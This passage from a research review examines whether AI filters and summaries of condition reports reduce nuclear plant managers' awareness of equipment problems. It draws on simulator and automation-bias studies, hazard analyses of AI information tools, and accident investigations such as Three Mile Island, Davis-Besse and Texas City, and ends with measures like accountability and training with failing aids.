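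The displays differed too. Operators in a full-scope simulator have the whole control room in front of them, and a well-designed display can show what the automation is doing. But Qing's students also had more information than they used, so providing information isn't enough. The questions may matter even more than the displays. Qing's were about the state of the plant, while those in the Halden questionnaire were about which readings were important. If both experiments had used the same measure, their results might have differed less.

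### AI diagnosis in the control room

Most of this evidence concerns automation that follows fixed rules. Researchers are now designing AI systems that diagnose faults from plant data, which is closer to what an AI filter does when it labels a report.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a display that shows operators the most likely diagnosis, the plant systems that contributed to it, and the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically. Operators can also check whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, and that models trained on simulators may perform worse with real plant data.

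One proposed design is meant to get operators to compare several possible diagnoses instead of accepting one. But it shows the leading diagnosis in a yellow panel, and the alternatives and their confidence levels appear only when an operator selects that panel. An operator in a hurry could see only one diagnosis. The researchers write that the design strengthens situation awareness, but they have not yet tested it with operators. They plan to do so with a plant simulator.

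Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, analysed how an AI and a human operator might hand control to each other. One hazard they list is a person taking over without fully knowing the state of the process. They derived these hazards from a model of the control system, without any participants. *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants*, from Idaho National Laboratory, reviews existing research rather than testing operators. Both works identify problems that designers should look for, but don't show how often operators would experience them.

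### What managers lack

The Halden crews could look up from the procedure and see the plant's instruments, whereas a manager reading a digest has nothing so immediate to check it against. The Halden result is therefore stronger support for tools that highlight important items and leave the rest in view, like the bold type in McGuire's daily report, than for software that closes reports.

Operators also regularly return to the simulator, where instructors make equipment fail and watch how they respond. Managers may attend simulator training too, but it teaches them how the plant behaves, not how a filter might mislead them. A manager could use an AI digest for years without practising with one that had left out something important.

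The simulator results apply fairly directly to US shift managers when they are judging the condition of a pump from the control room, because they normally hold a senior operator's licence and train with their crews. The results apply less well to a shift manager catching up on a week of condition reports, and least of all to a plant manager who never works at the controls.

Managers also have more to distract them than control-room crews do. Awareness may have risen at Halden because automation freed some of the crews' attention and they naturally directed it to the plant. A plant manager could just as easily direct it to other work, such as a budget.

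The simulator method would transfer well to management review groups. Researchers could give the groups several weeks of old condition reports in a few sessions, as digests written by AI for some groups and by a screening committee for others. They could add a report of a third leaking pump and have the filter leave it out, the kind of failure that Wickens and colleagues found missing at Halden. Then they could take the papers away and ask the managers which equipment was getting worse.

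## Studies of managers, reviewers and groups

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, or even to have surveyed or interviewed plant managers about what they know when an AI filter selects their information. The nearest evidence includes research on poorly informed executives at a nuclear utility, where people did the filtering, and engineers' analysis of an AI filter that serves executives at a space organisation. There is also research on reviewers and teams who rely on automation, but it hasn't included plant managers.

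### Executives who did not hear about a problem

In the nuclear case, workers at a commercial plant were supposed to isolate one component for a routine test but isolated another, which made an important piece of equipment unavailable. The plant investigated the error and attributed it to poor work practices and poor communication among the workers and their supervisors. It also found that the labelling was bad and that the workers hadn't properly used the tools for verifying the component.

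In *Mapping Data to Support Optimum Work Automation*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Murray, Flach and colleagues (2024) drew a different conclusion from the same timeline. They treat a utility as nested feedback loops in which executives set priorities, plant managers plan the work, supervisors oversee it and workers carry it out. Each level sends instructions down and depends on information coming back up. They went through the 16 steps of the incident, recorded which loop was weak at each one, and placed the most serious weakness at the top level.

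The utility's executives didn't know that supervision at the plant was poor, or that the work group responsible kept performing badly. No performance indicator tracked whether anyone was observing critical work. Murray and colleagues call this "unintentional filtering" of feedback from below. They think the plant might have avoided the incident if a management review meeting had discussed the problem.

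This is weak evidence about what the executives knew. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion depends on one expert's intuition, and the plant's investigators had read the same 16 steps and found the main causes much lower down. The plant staff who handle such investigations were "intrigued" when the team presented its analysis, but that does not mean they agreed with it.

If the analysis is right, executives can lose track of a plant even when software plays no part. The case also shows how hard it is to fix one filter by adding another. The researchers suggest an indicator that counts how often supervisors observe critical work, but executives would learn from it only that someone had watched, not what that person saw.

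Like the NRC, Murray and colleagues treat a lack of reports as a warning sign and want investigators to find out why it occurred. Software that only classifies reports can't detect the gap, because missing reports give it nothing to classify. The drop could show up if the software counted reports by department, provided someone had thought to ask for the count.

### What engineers think could go wrong

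The Idaho researchers mostly see AI as a remedy for human filtering. They want software to find patterns across condition reports that no expert has time to read, and to send each level of the organisation the information it needs. In an earlier report from the same programme, *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Joe, Hettinger and colleagues (2023) examined what such software would have to do. They call it *information automation*, meaning software that tailors information to a work process and delivers it to the people involved.

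System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of looking for hazards before an accident happens. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could cause them. They then map who controls what and what feedback each person gets, and look for ways an instruction could be missing, wrong or badly timed. Finally, they work out how each failure could happen.

Joe and colleagues applied the method to preventive maintenance at a typical nuclear plant and identified seven hazards:

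- damage to the reactor core or fuel
- a release of radiation
- unsafe conditions for staff
- an unplanned loss of generating capability
- an unplanned power outage
- a sustained financial loss
- damage to equipment

These are hazards of running a plant, and an AI filter could contribute to any of them. The analysis doesn't estimate how likely that is.

In the analysis, managers control the work of others. They authorise jobs, allocate staff and money, set schedules and priorities, and enforce standards. They base these actions on a mental picture that comes largely from feedback. The researchers listed 25 ways in which the actions could be ineffective and turned them into 27 requirements for the software. For example, a manager might authorise maintenance that clashes with other work, so the software must check for conflicts.

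In the last step of the analysis, which is the most relevant to awareness, Joe and colleagues describe two ways a manager could still approve the conflicting work. The manager could misunderstand correct information from the software, or the software could fail to report the conflict and the manager would approve the job without knowing about it. The second is an omission error, which the researchers identified in a system they were designing to prevent such mistakes.

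Their draft safety rules do less to address that risk. Three rules protect managers from getting too much information: the software must not overload people, give them excessive or extraneous information, or raise an alert before a signal reaches a set threshold. A separate list requires the software to detect abnormal conditions accurately and send the information to people who need to know. But somebody has to decide in advance who those people are, and a plant manager may not seem to need to know about a pump that drips three times a minute.

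The threshold rule could also work against the project's aim of finding weak signals, unless the software applies the threshold to groups of related reports as well as to each report. Joe and colleagues present the rules as preliminary. The maintenance analysis relied heavily on one team member's plant experience, and other industry experts were still to check it.

### An AI filter for executives

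The Aerospace Corporation, a US organisation that works on space programmes, built a filter much closer to one that might serve a plant manager. It picks out risks for executives from the weekly reports of line managers who deal with customers (Crombie and Byrne, 2023, *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*).

A language model first classifies each paragraph in the managers' reports as positive or negative in tone, and treats the negative ones as risks. A second model then compares the risks reported for different customers. Several managers might, for example, describe a shortage of supplies at a launch base in different words. If two risks are at least 65 percent similar, the software tags them as a possible risk to the whole enterprise and passes them to a person for review.

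Crombie and Byrne used STPA to look for hazards in the filter. Flawed logic could cause the model to miss a whole category of important risks. The model could also overlook a single important risor produce too many false alarms. Another hazard arises before the software is involved, when managers leave bad news out of their reports. The analysis produced more than 150 scenarios in which something could go wrong and more than 100 ways to reduce the risks. The chief engineer's office would periodically review the model's logic to guard against missing a category of risks.

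Both tests have weaknesses that a plant would need to consider before copying them. Engineers often describe serious problems in a neutral tone. A model that looks for negative language might pass over "Oil at bearing housing cover, three drops per minute" unless it had been trained on similar reports. The second test looks for problems that several customers share, which suits an organisation that wants to find common risks. At a plant, it might be good at connecting three leaking pumps but bad at detecting one with an unusual leak.

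Managers might also change how they write once they learn that negative paragraphs attract executives' attention. Some would exaggerate to get help, and others would choose milder words to avoid questions. The filter's accuracy on last year's reports would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on this year's.

The Aerospace executives had some protection because the filter was only one of five sources they used to identify these risks. The others included mission readiness reviews and work on strategic materials. A plant manager who reads an AI digest and also walks around the plant has similar protection. If the digest replaces the manager's other sources, the software becomes more dangerous even if its accuracy stays the same.

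Crombie and Byrne's hazard analysis is the closest match to an AI filter for plant managers in who receives the information and how. But it lists what could happen without giving the frequency, and Crombie and Byrne didn't test whether the executives knew more or less after the filter was introduced.

### Does more time help?

Executives and managers usually have longer to think than pilots do. In a July 2026 paper on AI in safety review, Adam Stein, who directs work on nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, considers how much extra time helps. He is writing about regulators' staff, who may spend months on one application.

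Stein accepts that less time pressure should help, but finds the evidence complicated. In one set of experiments he cites, time pressure had little effect on choices between possible gains, but it did affect choices involving possible losses and made people more sensitive to how the options were described. He concludes that extra time protects a review only if people use it to reason independently.

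His main argument is that reviewers may gradually stop checking an AI tool's work. For example, a regulator might introduce a tool that checks whether a long application is complete. Reviewers have the usual reasons to check a reliable tool less, and the applications are also too long for anyone to take in fully. As they check less, they get less practice at reviewing applications themselves. After two years, they may no longer be skilled enough to recognise a mistake, even if they decide to look.

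An auditor may not detect the change from the paperwork. If a reviewer copies the AI's reasoning into the record, the file still contains a justification and a signature.

Stein also points out that a very unreliable tool is less of a long-term danger, because an organisation would notice the errors and stop using it. The tools that remain in use will be those that are right often enough for people to trust them, so their continued use is weak evidence that anyone would catch their occasional mistakes.

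The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction based on research in other fields. Stein reports no new experiment and says that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited because few regulators use these tools yet. He cites reviews of automation research to support the claim that people become used to a tool over months or years, but he says most of that research concerns decisions people make in seconds or minutes.

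He illustrates the influence of organisations with the US Army's Patriot missile batteries. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system wrongly classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system and to training that put too little emphasis on checking its classifications. The case is evidence that an organisation can teach its people to rely too much on automation, but it is much weaker evidence about slow review, because the operators had only moments to decide.

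Plant managers fall somewhere between the two. A management review group that meets three times a week holds about 150 meetings a year, so its members would see far more AI output than someone reviewing a few large applications. Accepting that output could become a habit sooner. They would also have more chances to catch the tool's errors, as long as they still read enough of the original reports to recognise them.

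Researchers could test this prediction without waiting for an accident by planting the same kinds of error in a group's papers soon after a tool arrives and again two years later. If Stein is right, the group should catch fewer errors the second time, even if its members feel just as careful. A comparison group without the tool would show whether the decline came from people getting tired of the work.

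### Can a group catch what one person misses?

Groups often make decisions about condition reports. Linda Skitka and her colleagues compared how teams and individuals performed with automated aids. According to Stein, who cites research they published in 2000, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

This is surprising because a team should miss fewer events than one person. In the earlier experiment, students with an automated monitor missed about 41 percent of the events it didn't announce. If two people each missed 41 percent and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 17 percent of the time. For five people, the figure would be about 1 percent. If a team misses as many events as one person does, its members must be missing largely the same events, or noticing them and failing to act.

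A shared aid could cause this by directing everyone's attention to the same places. People may also check less because they assume a colleague has checked. Skitka's group found that feeling personally accountable reduced omission and commission errors, while having to follow a procedure did not give the same protection. This fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

Management review groups may still benefit from their members' different expertise and memories of earlier problems. The benefit depends on members reading the reports before they see the software's assessment or hear the most senior person's opinion.

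People with different jobs can still all miss the same thing. Joe and colleagues analysed an incident in which maintenance workers opened a cubicle at a nuclear plant and accidentally started an emergency diesel generator. The cubicle contained part of the equipment that controls the order in which safety systems connect to emergency power. The plant had scheduled the job for a reactor shutdown, but design delays pushed it back until the plant was running again.

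Several groups reviewed the work, and each could have pointed out the danger. The plant manager, the shift manager and a senior reactor operator all missed the cubicle's importance. Joe and colleagues suggest that everyone assumed someone else would take charge. Stein fears the same will happen when groups review AI output.

Their account also suggests a simpler explanation. The engineers who designed the modification had little reason to think about a drawer that wasn't part of it, and the contractors who did the work didn't know the plant well. Of the plant's many reviewers, operations was probably the only group that could have recognised the risk, and its staff were concentrating on the modification.

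AI played no part in the incident, but it could help or hurt in a similar one. An AI summary of the job might describe the modification accurately but leave out the other equipment in the cubicle. All the existing checks would then depend on the same text, and even an attentive operations manager would have nothing to react to. Software could instead compare every planned job with a list of cubicles that contain safety equipment and flag this one each time the schedule changed, which would add a check that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

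### How an AI filter differs from a human one

A plant manager could reasonably reply that none of this is new, since managers have always relied on summaries written by other people, who left things out. Line managers withhold bad news for reasons that don't affect software, such as fear of looking incompetent.

Human reporting can also be slow, and Joe and colleagues warn that the plant may have changed by the time information reaches a decision-maker. A manager could then respond to a problem that no longer exists, or undo a correction that was starting to work. An AI filter that delivers the same facts a week sooner would improve awareness even if it were no more accurate than a person.

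The fair comparison for an AI filter is therefore a real human digest, not a perfect one. But two filters with the same average accuracy can leave a manager knowing different things if their mistakes are distributed differently.

Suppose three reports of leaking pumps arrive over several months, and screening wrongly leaves out one report in ten. If a different person screens each report and their mistakes are unrelated, the manager will miss all three once in 1,000 times. At least two reports will get through about 97 percent of the time, which may be enough to reveal a pattern. If one model screens all three and its mistakes come from something the reports share, such as an unusual name for the pump, it will either pass all three or leave out all three. The manager will then miss the whole pattern one time in ten, although the average error rate is the same.

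Real filters fall between these extremes. Different workers may describe the leak differently, which gives the model more than one chance to classify it correctly. Human screeners on the same committee influence each other, and one person who writes every morning summary can repeat a mistake just as a model does. The risk is greatest when one model replaces several readers, and smaller when it replaces one overworked summary writer.

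A plant and its inspectors could also end up using the same model. Idaho National Laboratory created its MIRACLE tool after the NRC asked for help with inspecting plants' corrective action programs, because inspectors have to assess about two years of records at a time. The laboratory is now developing ways for plants to use MIRACLE too. If a plant and its inspectors both relied on it to group reports, the inspectors could overlook the same pattern that the plant had missed, and each would be reassured that the other had found nothing.

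Summaries add the risk of *overgeneralisation*, which means claiming more than the reports support. If tightening a fitting stopped one leak, slowed a second and made no difference to a third, a summary might read, "Maintenance resolved the leaks by tightening the fittings." A person could write that sentence too, but if a model tends to turn mixed results into simple statements, it may do so in every monthly summary, and managers could come to believe that tightening works.

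How often this happens will depend on the model, its instructions and the kind of text it summarises. An error rate for news articles or medical papers would be a poor estimate for condition reports, which are short, full of abbreviations and often incomplete. A better model should make fewer such mistakes, but a plant can't tell how many remain without comparing some summaries with the original reports.

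Finally, a manager can question the colleague who prepared the morning list. The colleague can say which item was nearly included, or admit to being uneasy about a pump without being able to explain why. A manager can also question a language model, and may get a faster answer with the source reports attached, but a colleague is more likely to mention the pump without being asked.

A software filter can keep a complete list of the reports it left out, with the label and confidence for each, and a manager could ask to see ten of them at random every week. Few plants may have had such a list before, because a person who skims 27 reports rarely records why 22 of them didn't seem worth mentioning.

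## Accident investigations: what managers did not see

After a serious accident, investigators reconstruct which warnings existed, who saw them and what those people decided, details that plant staff rarely record at the time. Four such investigations are relevant to AI filters, although none of the accidents involved one. The accidents happened between 1979 and 2005, when people, instruments and simple statistics determined what information reached managers. Unlike the experiments, these investigations show how organisations lost track of what was happening in real plants.

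### Correct readings of the wrong thing

At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, equipment failures at the Three Mile Island 2 reactor in Pennsylvania raised the pressure in its cooling system. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. According to *The Need For Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, but the Commission said it added to the operators' confusion.

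As in many automation surprises, the operators assumed that a command had been carried out, although other instruments gave better information. BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability*, a secondary account, lists a hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. It reports that two hours and 22 minutes passed before operators stopped the leak.

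A manager's dashboard can also show the status of paperwork in place of the condition of equipment. If a plant closes a condition report when someone raises a work order, the number of open leaks falls before a mechanic has worked on the pump. An AI summary that describes the leak as "addressed" would match the paperwork but wrongly suggest that the pump had been repaired.

The light misled the control room, and the plant's managers were poorly informed too. For the next four days, they did not understand the extent or seriousness of the accident. Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had written a memo about a similar event in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions.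 His warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, and no new instructions followed. The President's Commission agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on.

The engineer had already recognised the danger and explained it, but no one turned his warning into an instruction. A tool that searches operating experience by meaning might have found that memo, if it had been in the industry's records and someone had thought to search, but someone would still have had to issue the instruction.

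Executives at BP had a safety measure with a defect similar to the light's. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that BP measured its safety record by the number of injuries to individuals. Those injuries come mostly from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. *Process safety*, by contrast, means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous materials.

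Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a one-in-50 annual chance of a major explosion. Its managers halve the number of slips and falls but neglect equipment, which doubles the chance of an explosion to one in 25. In 96 years out of 100, there will be no explosion and the managers will see injuries fall by half. That figure is correct, but it doesn't measure the increased risk of an explosion.

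Better information about the refineries did exist. Claims Journal (2007) reported Merritt as saying that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits and information about risk. That wording leaves open which happened. The difference matters for AI filters because a better filter might have helped if the audits never reached the executives, but not if the executives read them and did nothing.

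The executives also made decisions that depended on the condition of the equipment. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, BP's chief executive ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending at the refineries after the company merged with Amoco in 1999, although much of the equipment at Texas City was in disrepair. Good injury figures may have made the cut easier to defend, but that is a guess about motives.

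The federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had much the same blind spot. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) describes OSHA's focus on facilities with high injury rates. OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998. An outside check is less useful when the inspector chooses sites by the same injury rates that reassure the company.

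In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the CSB called for better incident reporting, new safety indicators, and the appointment of a BP director with expertise in process safety. The new indicators would change what executives saw, but someone at the top also needed the expertise to understand them.

### Warnings that people saw and explained away

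The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had warnings in its own records of damage to the lid of its reactor vessel. On March 5, 2002, workers repairing a tube that passed through the lid saw the tube tip sideways, although more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Beside it they found a cavity with roughly the area of a postcard. The cavity went through the full 6.63 inches (17 centimetres) of steel to a thin stainless-steel lining, which was holding back the reactor's pressure even though it was not designed to.

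Plants of this type dissolve boric acid in the reactor's cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse, water leaked through a crack in the tube, and the acid ate away the lid. An NRC task force traced the missed warnings in *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid, of which staff could inspect only 50 to 60 percent | A condition report stayed open for nearly three years. Staff closed it partly on the assumption that dry acid was harmless |
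| 1998 | More deposits, although the bolted joints above the lid now leaked little or not at all | Staff blamed old leaks from those joints |
| Nov. 1998 to May 2001 | Acid on the coils of the containment building's air coolers | Staff cleaned the coolers 28 times |
| 1998 to 2002 | Rust and acid clogging the filters of radiation monitors that detect leaks | Staff moved the sampling points and installed temporary air filters |
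| April 2000 | "Mountains" of deposits on a video of the lid | Staff washed the lid, left some deposits and restarted the reactor |

The monitors were meant to detect reactor coolant leaks, but they became inoperable hundreds of times. The plant wrote three condition reports about them, and none mentioned that a leak might be clogging them. The new sampling points needed fewer filter changes but appeared to make the monitors worse at detecting leaks. The plant also asked the NRC to relax the rules on how many monitors had to work, and the NRC agreed in November 1999. Each step removed a nuisance but made the underlying fault harder to see, much as Bainbridge said automatic control can hide faults.

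The leakage limit contributed too. The plant could operate with up to one gallon (3.8 litres) a minute of leakage from unidentified sources. In the last four months of 1998, this leakage rose about tenfold but stayed under the limit. It fell after a repair in May 1999, but only to three to five times its long-term average. Managers who checked the leakage only against the limit would have found it acceptable both times, though a comparison with 1997 might have worried them. An AI filter that flags only reports above a fixed severity would hide the same kind of change.

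Some of this information did reach managers. In 2000, the clogged air coolers appeared routinely on the plant's list of issues. A senior manager watched the video of the lid, approved the use of water to clean it, and had no further involvement. Some managers knew that deposits remained when workers took the cleaning equipment away after the first day, and one said that the schedule had influenced the decision to stop. A former vice president did not consider the acid on the lid important, according to the task force's working notes (NRC, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting*, 2002).

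Managers at Davis-Besse had the first level of situation awareness, the basic facts, but not the second, an understanding of what the facts meant. In 1993, an industry group had analysed how a leaking tube could corrode the lid and estimated how fast this could happen, but engineers and managers at the plant were generally unaware of the estimate. The plant had also lost people who might have known. Its engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and 11 of its 21 system engineers had less than three years' experience in the job. Budget cuts and turnover had eroded experience in the way Bainbridge expected automation to.

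Staff at the plant had already learned from an earlier leak that red or brown deposits can be a sign of major corrosion. In 1998, acid from a leaking valve dissolved one of its steel nuts completely and 93 percent of another. In May 2001, a Davis-Besse engineer told an industry workshop that staff had failed to recognise what these deposits meant. His last slide read, "May your boric acid always be white!" At the time, red and brown deposits had been on the plant's reactor lid for at least five years.

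A screening model trained on the plant's past decisions would probably have learned to treat boric acid as routine, because the staff did. An AI summary might not have helped either. The work order for cleaning the lid ended with the phrase "performed without deviations", and a later evaluation mentioned no damage, so even an accurate summary of those records would have reassured a manager. Yet the task force found no evidence that anyone had inspected the centre of the lid after the cleaning.

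Software that grouped reports across systems would have had a better chance. The people who worked on the coolers, the monitors and the lid treated them as separate maintenance problems, but the reports shared references to boric acid and rust. A 1995 EPRI guidebook listed poor air cooler performance and high particulate readings as possible signs of a small leak. A current language model with access to the guidebook and the plant's reports could plausibly have made the connection. But it could have used only what people wrote down, and engineers told the task force that problems didn't always enter the corrective action program, because whoever reported one often had to fix it. Managers would also have had to take the result more seriously than they took the video.

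### Too much to read

Giving managers all the information unfiltered isn't a safe alternative. On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires followed a process upset at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. According to the British Health and Safety Executive's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control-room displays also gave no overview of the process, and the staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

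A flood of accurate information can leave people less aware. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to read and judge an alarm, and 20 arrive each minute. After ten minutes, the operator has read 60 of 200. If only one of the 200 identifies the real fault, and nothing distinguishes it from the others, there is a 30 percent chance that the operator has read it. No designer chose to hide the other 140 alarms, but the operator is still working from a selection, determined by which alarms happened to be at the top of the screen.

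Milford Haven doesn't isolate the effect of alarm overload, though. A control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, nearly the reverse of Three Mile Island. With fewer alarms, the operators might have worked this out sooner, but the reading would still have been false. HSE also lists poor maintenance and a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, so how much the alarms contributed is uncertain.

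Operators can overlook information even when there is little of it. At Three Mile Island, two lights showed that valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. According to the official report, as quoted by Physics Today, a yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. It took the operators eight minutes to notice the closed valves and open them.

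Plant managers' overload builds up over weeks, and they rarely face 20 alarms a minute. The President's Commission described a closer parallel in nuclear regulations, which by 1979 were so voluminous and complex that utilities, their suppliers and the NRC spent immense effort on compliance. The Commission thought this could harm safety, because people came to equate meeting the rules with being safe. Similarly, a manager who tries to read all 190 of a week's condition reports could finish them without having thought about any pump for long.

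The Milford Haven accident therefore supports part of the case for AI filters. The overview its operators lacked is a kind of summary, and ranking alarms by importance is a kind of classification. The accident gives less support to software that closes reports before managers see them, because an operator with a good overview could still have looked up any individual alarm.

### What case reports cannot show

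Investigators work backwards from an accident, which makes the important warning easy to pick out. Anyone who knows about the cavity at Davis-Besse will readily see rusty deposits as signs of corrosion. In 1998, the staff knew of several leaks that could explain what they saw, including leaks from the bolted joints above the lid and from safety valves that released steam into the containment building. The task force thought it reasonable to assume that the safety valves had added to the leakage. The staff's explanation was plausible at first, but it became much weaker when the filters kept clogging after they had repaired those valves.

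Investigators also rarely visit plants where the same judgment did no harm. Suppose 100 plants each dismiss a warning about a leak, and one later has an accident. Investigators find the dismissed warning there and reasonably call it a missed opportunity. But they can't tell from that one plant how often such warnings deserve attention, or what work the other 99 would have had to set aside to investigate theirs. There are hints of this problem in the real cases. An independent panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries, so those deficiencies can't fully explain why the explosion happened at Texas City. According to the NRC's notes, Arkansas Nuclear One, like Davis-Besse, was late in adding openings that would have made its reactor lid easier to inspect.

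Investigators' findings depend partly on where they look. Others who studied Three Mile Island had concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The President's Commission accepted their account of what the operators did but gave more weight to poor training, confusing procedures and lessons that nobody had passed on. At Texas City, the CSB deliberately followed the approach used to investigate the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster, which had given NASA's culture and structure as much weight as the immediate cause. That approach is more likely to uncover failures by managers. Those failures are still real, but the reports don't measure how much each cause contributed.

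Accident investigations are also a poor way to measure what people knew at the time. At Davis-Besse, an engineer told the task force that the plant's engineers had not known that red deposits meant corrosion. The task force noted that this was inconsistent with the 1996 condition report, which he had initiated himself. He may have forgotten, or he may have recorded the colour without understanding what it implied. Investigators could only question him years later, whereas researchers can pause a simulator and question an operator immediately.

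The largest gap is that successful filtering leaves no accident to study. Screeners correctly close thousands of reports about minor defects each year, and the time they save may let a manager catch something serious. The only record is of the repair, which doesn't show what might have happened otherwise. More accident reports would not fill this gap, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

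An accident at a plant with an AI filter would be just as hard to interpret. If the software had closed the report of a third leaking pump, investigators could find that report in the database within hours. To show that using software instead of people affected the outcome, they would also have to show that people would have kept the report open. That would be difficult because human screeners make mistakes too. At Davis-Besse, for example, people had nearly three years to consider the 1996 report before they closed it.

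## Measures to keep decision-makers informed, and how well they have been tested

To reduce the risk that an AI filter leaves managers uninformed, plants can change how people use its output, check the software, or give managers information that hasn't passed through the filter. Researchers have tested some of these measures on students, pilots or clinicians, but apparently none on plant managers. Stein recommends five measures for reviewers in nuclear regulation: independent checks, clear statements of uncertainty, links to the evidence, regular work without AI, and named responsibility for each judgment. He reports no trial of all five together.

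### Making someone answer for the decision

People may check a filter's output more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer omission and commission errors.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes simulated flights by students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. But in what appears to be a later account of the commercial pilots' flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that the accountability they imposed made no significant difference. Only the pilots' own sense of accountability was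 associated with better checking, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

Pilots may also feel so responsible already that an experimenter's instructions add little. If so, the same is probably true of managers, who sign off on decisions every day.

Stein wants the person who approves an AI-generated finding to answer for it, so that nobody can pass the responsibility to the team, the procedure or the software's good record. This takes almost no resources, but it could make people defensive. A manager who fears blame might send every doubtful report for investigation, or agree with the software because that is easier to justify afterwards. Stein therefore says organisations must also protect people who disagree with the AI, for instance by asking reviewers to record their doubts.

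People can't feel accountable for reports they don't know about, so a plant would also need a named person to answer for the reports that the software closes. EPRI's guide makes the corrective action team accountable for changes to automated decisions, and it doesn't list managers as a separate role.

### Practice with a filter that fails

Warning people that a tool can fail is much less effective than letting them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

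The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it caught all ten faults for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. It handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

When the aid missed the tenth fault, 80 percent of the students who had only received a warning missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with misses. These percentages probably represent eight students out of ten and two out of eleven, so the size of the effect is uncertain. By the second miss, the difference had almost disappeared, at 22 and 18 percent, apparently because the first group had learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training.

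Managers may gain more from such practice than the students did, because without it they could wait years for the experience that corrected the first group.

The training helped only with the kind of failure it contained. About 74 percent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with no real difference between the groups. A fifth of these students had looked at all the readings needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues also describe, students practised with false diagnoses instead. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. An exercise for managers should therefore include both a serious report that the filter leaves out and one that it labels wrongly.

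Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes further and concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Bahner's results don't contradict this, since nearly a fifth of the trained students still missed the tenth fault. The students also took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last until a manager needed it.

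At a plant, the test would mainly take up managers' time. Trainers could build a digest from a month of old condition reports, add the two errors, and show the managers afterwards what they had missed. Stein recommends repeating blind tests of this kind, because a falling detection rate would be an early sign of automation bias. He would also track how often people change the AI's output, though this is harder to interpret because they should make fewer changes if the software improves.

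### Judging before seeing the label

A committee member who has already decided that a leak is serious has a reason to question the AI's label of "low". Psychologists use the term *cognitive forcing function* for a rule that makes people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer, or that delays the answer.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, reports that forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But three such measures failed to reduce bias in an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They did least for people who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems.

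In Alberdi's study, telling mammogram readers to look at the image first was not enough, so the software should withhold its label until the reader has entered a judgment.

Labels can also influence people before they open a case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists whose worklist showed which examinations the AI had classified as normal. Some read all of those in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, because annotations from different viewers were hard to combine when colleagues met to discuss a case. If a plant hid the label on the report but left it in the list of reports, the label could still influence people before they opened the report.

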